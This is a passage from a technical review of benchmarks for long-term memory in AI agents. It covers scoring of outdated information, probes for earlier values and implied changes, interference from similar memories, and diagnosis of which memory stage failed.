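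Anyone reporting a stale rate should name the exact software release as well as the product, because releases can handle updates differently. An older release of Mem0 decided whether each new memory should update a stored one, but Murshed found that release 2.0.11 no longer did this when writing memories.

### Replies that mix current and outdated information

The stale rate works when the answer is a single name. A meal plan or a project summary can use several current facts and still include one that expired months ago. Memora's measure for such replies, described in *From Recall to Forgetting*, is Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

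$$\mathrm{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{MPA} - \lambda(1-\mathrm{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

Memory presence accuracy (MPA) is the share of required items that the reply includes, and forgetting absence accuracy (FAA) is the share of obsolete items that it leaves out. Each question has $N_{\text{presence}}$ required items and $N_{\text{forget}}$ obsolete ones, so the weight $\lambda$ is the obsolete items' share of all the items the judges check. The maximum keeps the score from going below zero.

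Suppose a question has four required items and two obsolete ones. The reply includes three of the required items and avoids one of the obsolete ones, so MPA is 0.75, FAA is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 2/6. The score is

$$0.75 - \tfrac{1}{3}(1-0.5) = 0.583$$

If a reply uses $k$ obsolete items, the penalty simplifies to $k/(N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}})$. In the example, using one obsolete item lowers the score by 1/6, while leaving out one required item lowers it by 1/4. The formula always penalizes an obsolete item less than a missing one, which may be the wrong priority for information such as a lifted or newly imposed medical restriction.

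Long version chains weaken the penalty further. For an attribute with one current value and 23 old ones, a reply that gives the current value and one old value still scores 0.96. Treating all the old values as a single item would lower that score to 0.5, which seems closer to how a user would judge an answer that names two coworking spaces.

Memora's histories come in weekly, monthly and quarterly versions, which average 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions per user. For six memory agents, the average penalty rose from 18.2 points in the weekly version to 29.5 in the quarterly one, on a 300-point scale that sums three tasks. The agents also included fewer of the required items when the histories were longer, so the penalty rose more steeply as a share of their score before the penalty, from about 12 to 29 percent.

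The penalty can change which system looks best. In the monthly version, MemoryOS scored 112.8 and Nemori 105.4 on required items alone. After the penalty, Nemori led 90.0 to 84.4.

However, the penalty can fall without the model getting better at using current values. For language models without a memory system, it dropped from 32.6 in the weekly version to 17.8 in the quarterly one. The researchers attribute this to histories that no longer fitted in the context window. The models repeated less outdated information because they saw less information overall.

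The researchers also examined 75 errors by hand, 25 from the best agent on each task. Outdated information caused 16 of the 25 errors in recommendations. In one case, the user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography. In the other two tasks, most errors came from retrieving only part of the information needed. Outdated preferences may do the most harm when the user asks for a suggestion, because nothing in the request prompts the agent to check which preferences are current.

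All six of Memora's agents used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, an old and small model by late 2026. AgingBench suggests that a newer model would help some of them much more than others. In its tests, switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6-luna more than halved the stale rate of one of the six, Mem0, but left those of two others, MemoryOS and A-Mem, almost unchanged.

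## Probes of earlier values, counts and consequences

An agent whose memory holds only the latest value of each attribute can pass every revision probe, but that memory won't help it answer a user who asks which coworking space they used before their current one, or a developer who asks what has changed since an old software version.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a memory that rewrites outdated records in place. An agent using it answered all 100 questions about current values correctly, but only 42 of 100 about earlier ones. In one case the memory had changed the user's profession from accountant to data scientist, and the agent could no longer say what the user did before. A plain search over unaltered records scored 95 on current values and 100 on earlier ones.

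### Three more probes from one version chain

The chain of coworking spaces from the revision probe can support three more questions. If the user has named $k$ versions before checkpoint $c$, the gold answers to the first two are

$$\mathrm{previous}(c) = v_{k-1}, \qquad \mathrm{count}(c) = k$$

At session 8 the user has named QuirkHub and then ZenCubicle, so the previous value is QuirkHub and the count is 2. By session 200 the count is 40.

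A question about the count needs careful wording because forty versions make only 39 changes, and a user who returns to an old space adds a version but not a new name. In AgingBench's first planted line, the user has also "switched to a new coworking space", which implies an earlier one that they never named. The question "How many coworking spaces have I told you about?" avoids these problems as long as no name repeats.

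The third probe needs one extra fact that depends on the chain. Suppose the user says in session 7 that they park in the garage under ZenCubicle, and never mentions parking again. Once they move, the old answer to "Where do I park for work?" may no longer be true, so the gold answer becomes "not known". If the user had also said that they would take the tram from OrbitHaven, the gold answer after that move would be that they take the tram.

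### What happened as the versions multiplied

When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of versions from 6 to 30 in their 200-session histories, accuracy on the current value fell from 0.97 to 0.32 with Naive RAG but stayed at 0.83 or above with full context. They also asked for the previous value and the number of versions:

| Question | Memory | 6 versions | 10 versions | 20 versions | 30 versions |
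|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous value | Naive RAG | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Previous value | Full context | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Number of versions | Naive RAG | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Number of versions | Full context | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

With 30 versions and the full history in context, the reader usually gave the correct current value but almost never the correct number of versions. Each full-context figure is based on 36 answers, so 0.06 means two correct counts, but the drop from 33 correct answers to two is far too large to be chance.

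Naive RAG's decline follows closely from its limit of ten rounds per search. Suppose those ten are a random draw from the $n$ versions. The latest version is then among them with probability $10/n$. To identify the previous value the reader needs the latest two, which has probability

$$\frac{10}{n}\cdot\frac{9}{n-1}$$

For 20 versions, this predicts scores of 0.50 for the current value and 0.24 for the previous one, and the observed scores were 0.53 and 0.21. For 30 versions, it predicts 0.33 and 0.10, and the observed scores were 0.32 and 0.08. The count was zero in both cases, as predicted. The reader could search up to five times, but the fit suggests that repeated searches for "coworking space" mostly returned the same rounds.

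Returning 30 or 40 rounds per search would probably recover the current value. It would help less with the count, since the full-context reader had every round and still failed.

### Earlier states in articles, code and conversations

*MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same abilities on more varied material. The benchmark, from the University of North Carolina and the University of Texas, has about 15,600 questions in four domains: short synthetic stories about people and objects, simulated conversations with changing preferences, Wikipedia revision histories, and GitHub commits. Each history contains 86 updates on average.

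Some questions ask for a single value, either the latest or an earlier one, such as the county champion named "two edits prior". Others require the system to count, order or combine several values. The table gives average accuracy for six of the seven systems tested, all with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the reader.

| Domain | Current state | Earlier state | Several values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic stories | 71% | 31% | 49% |
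| Wikipedia revisions | 36% | 23% | 18% |
| GitHub commits | 73% | 23% | 27% |
| Conversations | 9% | 7% | 11% |
| All | 47.5% | 21.0% | 26.5% |

The GitHub row is the clearest example of a system that retains the current state but not earlier ones. In the conversations, even answers about the current state were nearly always wrong, so the small gap in accuracy between current and earlier states means little.

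The seventh system, SimpleMem, ran with a different reader, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It had one of the lowest stale rates in AgingBench with gpt-6-luna. Here it correctly answered 83.0 percent of questions about the current state of code, but only 13.1 percent of questions about earlier states. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to its compression, which merges near-identical revisions and drops the record of which revision a fact came from.

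The averages don't show the best that current models can do. Lee and colleagues capped the Qwen reader at 65,000 tokens, while the Wikipedia histories average 195,000, so in the "full context" condition it often can't have received the whole history. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which has a million-token context window, scored over 80 percent on the single-value questions with full context.

Accuracy on earlier states fell as more revisions separated them from the latest one. The drop was steepest for full context and the two search-based systems, and milder for agents that build a memory as they read.

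Lee and colleagues also questioned the systems after every five facts in the synthetic stories. Accuracy was lower in stories of 81 or more facts than in stories of at most 10. It fell from 98 to 44 percent with full context, from 95 to 41 percent for the memory agent Mem-α, and from 70 to 26 percent for ordinary retrieval. On earlier-state questions alone, accuracy with full context fell from 94 to 9 percent. Part of this decline occurs because the long stories include harder questions than the short ones. For example, "Where was Daniel for the sixteenth most recent time?" has no answer until Daniel has been in sixteen places.

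Asking for the value "sixteen versions ago" also requires the system to count backwards, even if it has kept every value. When Lee and colleagues added dates to the facts and the questions, most of the extra difficulty at long distances disappeared, both for systems given the full context and for those using retrieval. A test of earlier values should therefore include some questions that identify the version by date ("Where was I working in March?"). An agent that answers those correctly but fails on "sixteen versions ago" has kept the earlier values but can't count back to the right one.

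### Lost memory or bad counting?

A count can be wrong because the store lost a version, the search missed one, or the reader had them all and miscounted. The first two causes can't explain AgingBench's full-context result, because that setup had no store or search.

The remaining decline is still ambiguous because the reader had to find 30 short statements in about 444,000 tokens and then add them up. If it handled each version correctly with the same fixed probability, the 92 percent accuracy at six versions would fall to $0.92^5$, or 66 percent, at thirty. Even a true six-version accuracy of 80 percent would give 33 percent. The observed 6 percent means the reader made more mistakes per version as the chain grew. Accuracy on the previous-value question, which needs no addition, also fell to 0.64, so part of the decline comes from finding the versions or putting them in order.

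Results on MINTEval's synthetic stories also suggest that the reader model is a source of error. The stories average about 300 tokens, yet Qwen counted correctly only 40.5 percent of the time when given the whole story. With retrieval, it reached 80.0 percent, so it can count, and the surrounding facts may have interfered.

The control that would tell is to give the reader only the statements that name a version, in date order, and ask for the count again:

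- If accuracy recovers, the reader can count and the difficulty was finding the statements.
- If accuracy stays low, the reader can't count reliably, and the probe says little about memory.

Zhu and colleagues built a similar condition to diagnose other failures. When they ran it on the 50-session histories, the reader got 97 to 98 percent of probes right. Those probes ask for a count of at most six items, so the result doesn't show how well the reader would do with 30 versions.

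An easier check is to ask the agent to list every value and have a program count the list. If the list is complete but the agent's own total is wrong, the error is arithmetic, and if the list is short, the agent failed to find or keep some values. AgingBench's prompt allows only a number as the answer, so the agent can't list the values first. Scoring is also all or nothing, so 29 and 3 are equally wrong when the answer is 30. Recording the size of the error would separate such answers with little extra work. When Lee and colleagues had a model grade answers with partial credit, average counting scores rose from 27.3 to 35.6 percent.

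A memory that rewrites itself can actually lose earlier values and counts. MemAgent, which overwrites its memory after each chunk of text, generally did better on MINTEval's counting and earlier-state questions when it read larger chunks and so rewrote less often. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such state in an explicit, structured form that the system updates as it writes. A dated table of coworking spaces would work, since a program can count its rows.

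### Changes that the user never spells out

The parking question is harder to write than the other two because someone has to decide what follows from a change. Three benchmarks handle this in different ways.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) relies on common sense to connect a later statement to the earlier one it undermines. One language model writes the early statement, such as that the user cycles to work every day. Another writes a later statement that undermines it without mentioning it, such as that the user broke a leg playing basketball. An automated judge and human reviewers check each of the 400 cases, and the two statements are placed in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. In some cases both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects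 another, as when the broken leg affects how the user gets to work.

Each case has three questions. In one case, the first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work, the second assumes that the user does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and the third is an ordinary request for a commute plan.

The weakness of this approach is that its expected answers depend on judgment. In one case, a user who lives in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The agent is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but someone visiting Arizona could say the same thing.

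*MEME* (2026) avoids the problem by having the user state the dependency. For example, the user might say they will switch to a medication called Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure, and later report high blood pressure. The correct answer to a question about their medication is then Thrynexol. In other cases the user says only that one fact depends on another, such as where they live, and the correct answer after a move is "uncertain". *MEME*'s 100 histories come from two hand-made graphs of these dependencies.

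An agent that never stored the fact will also answer "uncertain", so *MEME* gives credit only if the agent also answered correctly before the change. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reuses the *MEME* data but scores only the answers after the change, so its scores on these questions may not be comparable with *MEME*'s.

Wang and colleagues give their PACMI system the links between memories directly. Each of their 100 cases has six stored memories, three of them in a chain where the second depends on the first and the third on the second. New evidence replaces the first memory in the chain. The three memories outside the chain should stay unchanged, including one that merely resembles the replaced memory.

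### Did correcting the store correct the answers?

PACMI marks a replaced memory as superseded and passes a warning along the chain of linked records. It labelled every affected record correctly, but since the links came with the data, this shows only that the program works. When Wang and colleagues stopped the system from passing warnings, wrong answers rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.057$). There were just seven records and the prompt had room for five, so the reader model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway.

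Before answering, PACMI also checks whether the question assumes something outdated and, if so, tells the reader. This step mattered much more, since accuracy on such questions fell from 97 to 50 percent without it.

The results from STALE are more mixed. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes to a different attribute.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request |
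|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro, full context | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% |

When LightMem failed, the record it needed was seldom missing. Its search returned the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct questions, but LightMem still answered 56.1 percent of those questions incorrectly. When the new evidence first arrived, the old record was among the three closest entries in 60.5 percent of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3 percent of those old records as needing an update.

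Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to make that judgment. After each session, a model checks whether older records that the new information might affect still hold, and retires those that don't. CUPMem's overall accuracy was 68.0 percent, compared with 17.8 for LightMem and 55.2 for Gemini-3.1-pro, the best model tested without a memory system. But most of the gain came on questions that mention the old fact. When asked for a commute plan, the agent still acted on the change less than half the time. CUPMem also blocks false assumptions when it answers, so its scores don't show how much correcting the records helps on its own. It used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to answer the questions, and a stronger model might make better use of the same records.

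On *MEME*, six memory systems running on gpt-4.1-mini averaged 3 percent on questions where a stated rule determined the new value and 2 percent on those where the correct answer was "uncertain". Retrieving up to 40 items instead of five did not improve scores on the rule questions, even though the prompt contained both the rule and the change in 45 percent of the failures at the two largest retrieval settings. An answer prompt that set out the reasoning steps raised one search-based system's scores to 34 and 42 percent respectively, so in that system the model answering the questions had been failing to combine facts already in its prompt.

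The largest improvement came from working out the effects of a change when it arrived. Claude Opus 4.7 kept a single file of notes recording which facts depended on which, and when a fact changed, it updated the facts that depended on it. Scores reached 32 and 60 percent, at about 23 times the cost of the same setup with gpt-4.1-mini. The ceiling was 60 and 80 percent, which the reader, Claude Sonnet 4, scored when given only the relevant facts.

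Those rewrites also lost past values. On the same 20 histories, accuracy at listing an attribute's past values in order was 70 percent with gpt-4.1-mini's notes and 20 percent with Opus's. An evaluator who tests only for consequences would choose Opus's notes without learning that they had lost much of the past, so there is good reason to also ask for the previous value from the same store.

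## Interference probes: do similar memories get in the way?

An interference probe tests whether an agent can still recall a fact that never changes as the history fills up with similar material. Suppose an agent gives the user's library number correctly at session 8 but answers with the uncle's number at session 50. The user's number is still in the store and was never updated, so something else in the history probably caused the error.

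### Four kinds of competitor

The evaluator builds the probe by keeping the question, the target statement and the gold answer the same while adding competing memories. The lifestyle timeline in AgingBench has four kinds of competing memories, attached to three probes.

| Competitor | Probe | Example | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's value (a rival) | The user's library number | "My uncle's library membership number is 98723" | The agent answers 98723 |
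| Same-topic talk without a value | The user's library number | The user asks about the library's book fair | The number drops out of the search results |
| Look-alike chain | Where the budget app's developer is based | Sophia's investment tool, its developer Finovatech, and Riverton City | The agent answers Riverton City |
| Near miss | How many vendors the festival had | Organic Eden, which the user considered but didn't choose | The agent counts more than six |

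A rival memory can match the question better than the target memory does. The uncle's sentence is entirely about a library number, while the user gives their own number in the middle of a request to book a study room. The word "my" doesn't help a search much in telling the two apart, since both sentences contain it.

Conversation on the same topic contains no wrong answer for the agent to repeat. It can only do harm by taking up places in the search results or space in a summary. Counting wrong answers won't reveal this harm, so the evaluator has to check what the reader model received.

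Look-alike chains test for interference because their later messages don't name the app. In one such probe, six of seven memory systems answered with the bank linked to someone else's app.

Near misses test whether the agent applies the condition in the question. An agent that forgets one vendor that meets the condition and wrongly counts Organic Eden still gives the correct answer, six, which is another reason to ask for the names as well as the number.

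A test gets harder as the competing memory gets closer to the correct one, but if they are too close, the gold answer becomes debatable. In one example, the user's favourite cosmetics brand is VelvetEssence, and the competing memory is of a brand that a roommate has persuaded the user to try. If the user had tried that brand and loved it, a careful reader could reasonably name either as the favourite. The full-context check guards against this ambiguity.

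### The crowding drop

Zhu and colleagues measure interference by the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in the store, which they call the crowding drop. Let $F_c$ be the set of facts whose gold answer is in the store at checkpoint $c$, and let $x_f(c)$ be 1 if the agent answers correctly about fact $f$ and 0 otherwise. With $c_1$ and $c_K$ as the first and last checkpoints,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(c) = \frac{1}{|F_c|}\sum_{f \in F_c} x_f(c), \qquad D = \mathrm{Acc}(c_1) - \mathrm{Acc}(c_K)$$

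Suppose the store holds all eight facts at session 8 and the agent answers all eight correctly. At session 50 the store holds four, and the agent answers three of those correctly. The crowding drop is $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$, although the agent now gets only three of the original eight right. The four missing facts count as compression loss. Including them in the crowding drop too would count them twice, and would lead an engineer to work on search when the facts are no longer in the store.

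Because the measure is restricted to stored facts, the set of facts changes between checkpoints. The facts that remain may be the easy ones, and there may be very few. With gpt-6-luna, the Consolidating memory kept about 3 percent of 144 facts, so its crowding drop at session 50 depends on four or five answers, while the self-managed notebook's drop depends on about 131. An evaluator should report these counts, and can also compute both accuracies on only the facts in the store at both checkpoints.

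The measure also has the same weakness as the store check. The notebook that recorded VelvetEssence as a shop still contained the name at session 20, so a test that ended there would count the agent's wrong answer as crowding, even though a badly written note helped cause it.

### What AgingBench found

| Memory system | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Naive RAG | 0.37 | 0.37 |
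| MemoryOS | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| LightMem | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Mem0 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| SimpleMem | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Self-managed | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Consolidating | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Summarize | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Naive RAG gives the cleanest result because it keeps every round of conversation, so all eight sampled facts count at every checkpoint. Its accuracy fell by 37 percentage points with both models, from about 95 to 58 percent with gpt-4o-mini and from about 99 to 62 percent with gpt-6-luna. The standard error is about 4 percentage points in each case.

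The better model didn't reduce the drop at all with Naive RAG, but it cut the drop from 0.85 to 0.06 when the whole history was in the prompt. The competitors were the same in both setups. A strong model can apparently pick out the user's own number when it sees the whole history, but with Naive RAG it depends on what the search returns.

A rough calculation shows how similar memories could make the search fail. By session 50, 13 rounds give somebody's library number and six more discuss the library. A search returns ten rounds. If it picked them at random from the 13, it would include the user's own number 77 percent of the time. If it picked from all 19, it would do so 53 percent of the time. The observed 58 and 62 percent lie between these figures. Searches aren't random and the reader can try again with other words, so the calculation shows only that results of this size are plausible.

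Zhu and colleagues also report that as competing memories accumulate, the agent, running on gpt-4o-mini, rarely declines to answer and increasingly gives another person's value. AgingBench's answer format discourages refusals, so to measure how often a deployed agent would decline, an evaluator should repeat the probes with the product's own instructions.

### More text or more competitors?

A decline in accuracy over time doesn't prove that similar memories caused it. Between sessions 8 and 50, the history grows from roughly 20,000 tokens to 122,000, the target fact gets 42 sessions older, and the number of rivals and same-topic rounds per fact rises from zero to 18. Any of these changes could lower accuracy.

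AgingBench includes control questions about facts that are never updated and, by design, have no similar memories competing with them. Naive RAG still answered at least 96 percent of these correctly after 200 sessions, so age and volume alone evidently did little damage there. This is one reason to blame similar memories for errors on the fact probes, but the comparison is loose because the controls ask about different attributes.

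A direct test would build the same timeline with and without rival memories. AgingBench can vary the number of rivals, but the published experiments that change one setting at a time vary the number of versions, the length of chains and the size of sets instead.

### The same case with different additions

Ding and colleagues designed their *Controlled Memory Interference* study to separate the two explanations. They took 50 travel-planning cases in which a traveller's earlier preference has given way to a new one, and the agent has to use the new one. The question, the target memory, its position and the expected answer stay the same in every version of a case. Only the added memories differ, with 0, 2, 4 or 8 of one of these kinds:

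- **Matched neutral:** memories with the same template and length that don't affect the preference in question.
- **Unrelated:** memories about other people, things or attributes.
- **Repeated history:** further statements of the traveller's earlier preference.
- **Same-slot conflict:** memories that give a competing value for the same preference.

For each question, a search returns three memories and DeepSeek-v4-pro answers from them. The researchers tried BM25, a standard search method that scores shared words, and an embedding search. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent used the valid update, with eight memories added.

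| Added memories | Word-based search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Matched neutral | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Repeated history | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Same-slot conflict | 0.34 | 0.40 |

With word-based search, eight unrelated memories cost 0.02 and eight conflicting ones cost 0.50. The number of additions is the same, so nearly all of the damage came from what they were about. With embedding search, the costs were 0.18 and 0.44. The total can be split into a part due to volume and a part due to the relationship between the memories:

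$$\underbrace{0.84-0.40}_{0.44} = \underbrace{(0.84-0.66)}_{\text{volume: } 0.18} + \underbrace{(0.66-0.40)}_{\text{relationship: } 0.26}$$

The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.12 to 0.40 for the relationship part and 0.34 to 0.62 for word-based search. Under both methods, therefore, similarity did harm beyond the harm caused by volume.

The sizes of the two parts depend on the filler. For embedding search, volume accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.44 when the filler is matched neutral memories. An evaluator should choose the filler before seeing the results, or report results for both kinds.

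With word-based search, two repetitions of the old preference were enough to lower the score from 0.84 to 0.50, and adding more made no further difference. With embedding search, the score fell to 0.58 with two repetitions, 0.40 with four and 0.38 with eight. A few competing memories can fill a search that returns only three, so a system that returns ten would probably need more of them before it failed.

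In a separate series, Ding and colleagues added noise to increase the whole collection from 3 to 135 memories. The score with word-based search barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.53. With embedding search it fell from 0.50 to 0.38, with a low of 0.31 at an intermediate size. The confidence intervals are wide, but the noise didn't cause a collapse like the one caused by eight conflicting memories.

Interference also depends on the embedding model. The researchers repeated the search with four models. Adding eight conflicting memories lowered the share of searches that returned the target in the top three by 42 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding eight neutral memories lowered it by at most 8 points with three of the models, but by 32 with the fourth, E5-Mistral. A finding that volume is harmless may therefore not hold for a different embedding model.

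None of the study's four kinds of added memory is another person's value for the same attribute, so it doesn't show how much harm an uncle's number does in the library-card problem. A fifth set, giving other travellers' preferences, would test that kind of interference. The two harmful kinds concern the traveller's own preference, which makes them closer to revision than to interference in the narrow sense. The experiment is still good evidence that the content of added memories can matter far more than their number. Because the study supplies the memories ready-made, it tests searching and answering but not writing memories.

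### Did the right memory arrive, and did the agent use it?

Competitors can keep the target out of the search results, or they can arrive alongside it and mislead the reader. Ding and colleagues separate these by writing the agent's success rate as a product. If $T$ means that the target is among the three results and $A$ means that the agent answers correctly, then

$$P(A) = P(T) \times P(A \mid T)$$

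This holds because their scoring treats every case without the target as a failure, even if the agent guesses right. With eight additions, the results were:

| Search | Added memories | Target in results | Correct when it was | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Matched neutral | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Word-based | Repeated history | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Word-based | Same-slot conflict | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
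| Embedding | Matched neutral | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Embedding | Repeated history | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | Same-slot conflict | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

With word-based search, the agent answered correctly every time the target memory was retrieved. Conflicting memories therefore caused errors only by disrupting retrieval, and a better reader would not have helped. Embedding search failed to retrieve the target in nearly half of the cases, and the agent answered incorrectly in about a quarter of the rest.

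The middle column of results needs caution. The perfect score for word-based search comes from only 17 of the 50 cases, and it is higher than the 0.84 with neutral memories. The cases in which the search still found the target were probably also easier to answer, since conflicting memories can't have made the reader better. Ding and colleagues therefore treat these figures as descriptive, not causal.

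### A second score for holding on to the right value

An agent could do well on the travel cases by always adopting the newest value it finds. To catch this, Ding and colleagues kept the same 50 cases and additions but made the later value a one-time exception, then asked for the traveller's usual preference. For example, if a traveller who normally wants a private room shares one on a single trip, the right answer is still a private room. The researchers call the score on this task stability and the score on valid updates plasticity.

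After eight repetitions of the earlier preference, stability stayed at its starting value of 0.92 under both kinds of search, while plasticity fell by 0.34 under one and 0.46 under the other. This suggests the agent became biased towards the old value, which is the right answer in the reversed task. Under embedding search, conflicting memories lowered both scores, stability to 0.54 and plasticity to 0.40. A bias towards old or new values would lower only one score, so here the agent seems to have lost track of the preference.

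The phrasing of a competing memory also affects how much harm it does. In another test, the researchers added an invalid memory to each case and counted how often the agent adopted it. The agent adopted it in at most 2 percent of cases when it was merely recent. When it was worded as a lasting update, the share rose to 23 percent with word-based search and 12 percent with embedding search. Wording it as an official correction raised the share slightly further. If a test's competing memories sound like announcements and its neutral additions sound like small talk, the comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from that of phrasing.

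### When similar material does no harm

Some results seem to contradict the idea that similarity causes interference. Lee and colleagues inserted one, three or five irrelevant sentences between the facts of their short synthetic stories. Some sentences came from novels, and others had the same simple form as the facts. For ordinary retrieval, the sentences from novels did more damage, because the search returned them more often. With the full story in the prompt, the type of sentence made no significant difference.

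The conflict is smaller than it looks because Lee and colleagues removed any added sentence that had the same subject and object as a real fact, to keep the answers unchanged. The additions therefore resembled the facts in style but rarely offered another answer to the question, whereas an uncle's library number does. The result still shows that unrelated text isn't necessarily a harmless control. The unrelated memories in the travel cases weren't harmless under embedding search either.

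Whether similar material lowers accuracy also depends on the question. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) varied how closely a fixed number of other problems in a prompt resembled the target problem. Across five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, closer resemblance lowered accuracy on maths problems and especially on analogies, where the other problems suggested a competing operation or rule. It did not lower accuracy when the model had to follow a chain of statements about named entities, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

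Those models had no memory to search, but their results still apply to writing probes. If a question contains a name found only in the target statement, the agent can use that name to rule out the competitors. "What's the number I gave when I booked the study room?" would be much easier than "Can you remind me of the number for my library account?" Real users ask both kinds of question, so a test could include both and score them separately to measure how much a distinctive cue reduces interference.

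Other studies show that performance declines as similar memories accumulate, but they don't isolate the cause. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests models on questions where a user's memories conflict and no single answer is right. In 60 such cases, models received the conflicting memories along with zero to six others from the same domain. With six added memories, the average quality score fell from 13.26 to 12.63 (about 5 percent) according to one judge model and from 13.35 to 12.48 (about 7 percent) according to another. Comparing the same cases with and without the added memories is a strength, but the study had no control with an equally long set of neutral memories to separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

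*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on conversations over many sessions and found that longer histories and similar distractors both degraded performance. Removing distractors also shortens the history, so comparing performance before and after removal could confuse the two effects. Replacing each distractor with neutral text of the same length avoids this problem.

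### Do a few memories cause most of the harm?

*When Memories Collide*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, studied agents that moved from one domain of tasks to another, where memories that had once helped began to get in the way. It reports that this interference was concentrated in a minority of items. If a few memories cause most errors, an engineer could find and fix those instead of redesigning the whole search.

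The paper's remedy includes a ledger that tracks how much interference each item causes, and an encoding meant to keep memories from overlapping. In follow-up experiments with a different model, the ledger accounted for most of the improvement, which fits the idea that some items are much more harmful than others. But the finding may not carry over to facts about a user, because old task experience in a new domain is quite different from a dozen people's library numbers.

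An evaluator can look for the same pattern in AgingBench, but a simple count of the rivals named in wrong answers would mislead. At session 50, Naive RAG with gpt-4o-mini got about 60 of 144 fact probes wrong, and the probed facts had 1,728 rivals in total. Even if every wrong answer named a different rival, more than 96 percent of the rivals would appear harmless, so the errors would look concentrated just because there are far more rivals than errors.

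A better method is to run several memory systems on the same timelines and check whether they give the same rival memory in place of a given fact. If each system picked one of 12 rivals at random, two wrong answers would agree one time in 12. Much higher agreement would suggest that particular memories are interfering. The evaluator can confirm that one of them is causing the error by replacing it with neutral text and asking again. The same replacement test works for same-topic conversation, which can displace the target memory without appearing in an answer.

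### Minimum controls

A probe can have well-chosen competitors and still reward a shortcut. AgingBench's competitors all come after the user's own facts, so a program that always returned the first library number in the history would get the fact probe right at every checkpoint without tracking whose number it was. Its crowding drop would be zero, so the interference score alone would not reveal the shortcut. The revision probes would, because they require the latest value.

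Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, check for such shortcuts by scoring simple rules, such as always choosing the most recent value, alongside the memory systems. They also test a reader that receives only the relevant sessions, without filler or near misses. Across all four test types, it answered 93.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 88.8 percent for a reader given the full history. The confidence intervals overlap, so the extra material may have reduced accuracy only slightly.

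A sound interference probe needs at least these controls:

1. **A neutral twin.** Build two histories with the same target, in the same position, and the same question. Add competitors to one and neutral rounds of equal number, length and phrasing to the other. The difference in accuracy at the last checkpoint is the effect of similarity.
2. **A version with no additions.** Comparing it with the neutral twin gives the effect of volume.
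3. **A store check and a saved copy of what the reader received**, as for the other probes.
4. **Some competitors before the target.** Otherwise the earliest value is always right. It is best to do this for only some of the facts, since early competitors can already lower the score at the first checkpoint.
5. **A probe that rewards the opposite habit.** For an agent that favours old values, this is a valid update, and for one that favours new values, it is a one-time exception.
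6. **A strong reader with the full history.** If it also names the competitors, the question may be ambiguous.

A test with more cases can detect smaller effects. With 50 paired cases, the travel study's confidence intervals for the effect of similarity were 28 points wide. That was narrow enough to establish a fall of 26 or 48 points, but detecting a 10-point difference between two memory systems would take several times as many cases.

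## Finding which stage of memory failed

A wrong answer can come from writing, retrieval or use, and repairing the wrong stage leaves the answer as it was.

### Six identical wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues followed one such error through seven memory systems, with gpt-6-luna as both the internal model and the reader. The user names their budget app, PennyTrack, in session 6 and says in session 7 that it works with ZephyrBank. The user later mentions that Alex's finance tracker is CoinWatch (session 34) and that CoinWatch works with StarlingBank (session 40). At session 50, the probe question is which banking service the user's budget app integrates with. Six of the seven systems answer StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank.

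Each memory system gave the reader different material. Naive RAG ranked "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" first, followed by the line about ZephyrBank and the one naming PennyTrack. It didn't retrieve the messages about CoinWatch, so nothing showed that "it" was someone else's app. Mem0 had also stored the StarlingBank line without its subject, and nothing in its store linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. Summarize kept PennyTrack but dropped its bank, and Consolidating kept only Alex's app and bank. The self-managed notebook recorded both apps with their owners, and its answer was correct.

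### Replacing one stage at a time

To tell these cases apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same probe under three conditions. The reader is the same in all of them.

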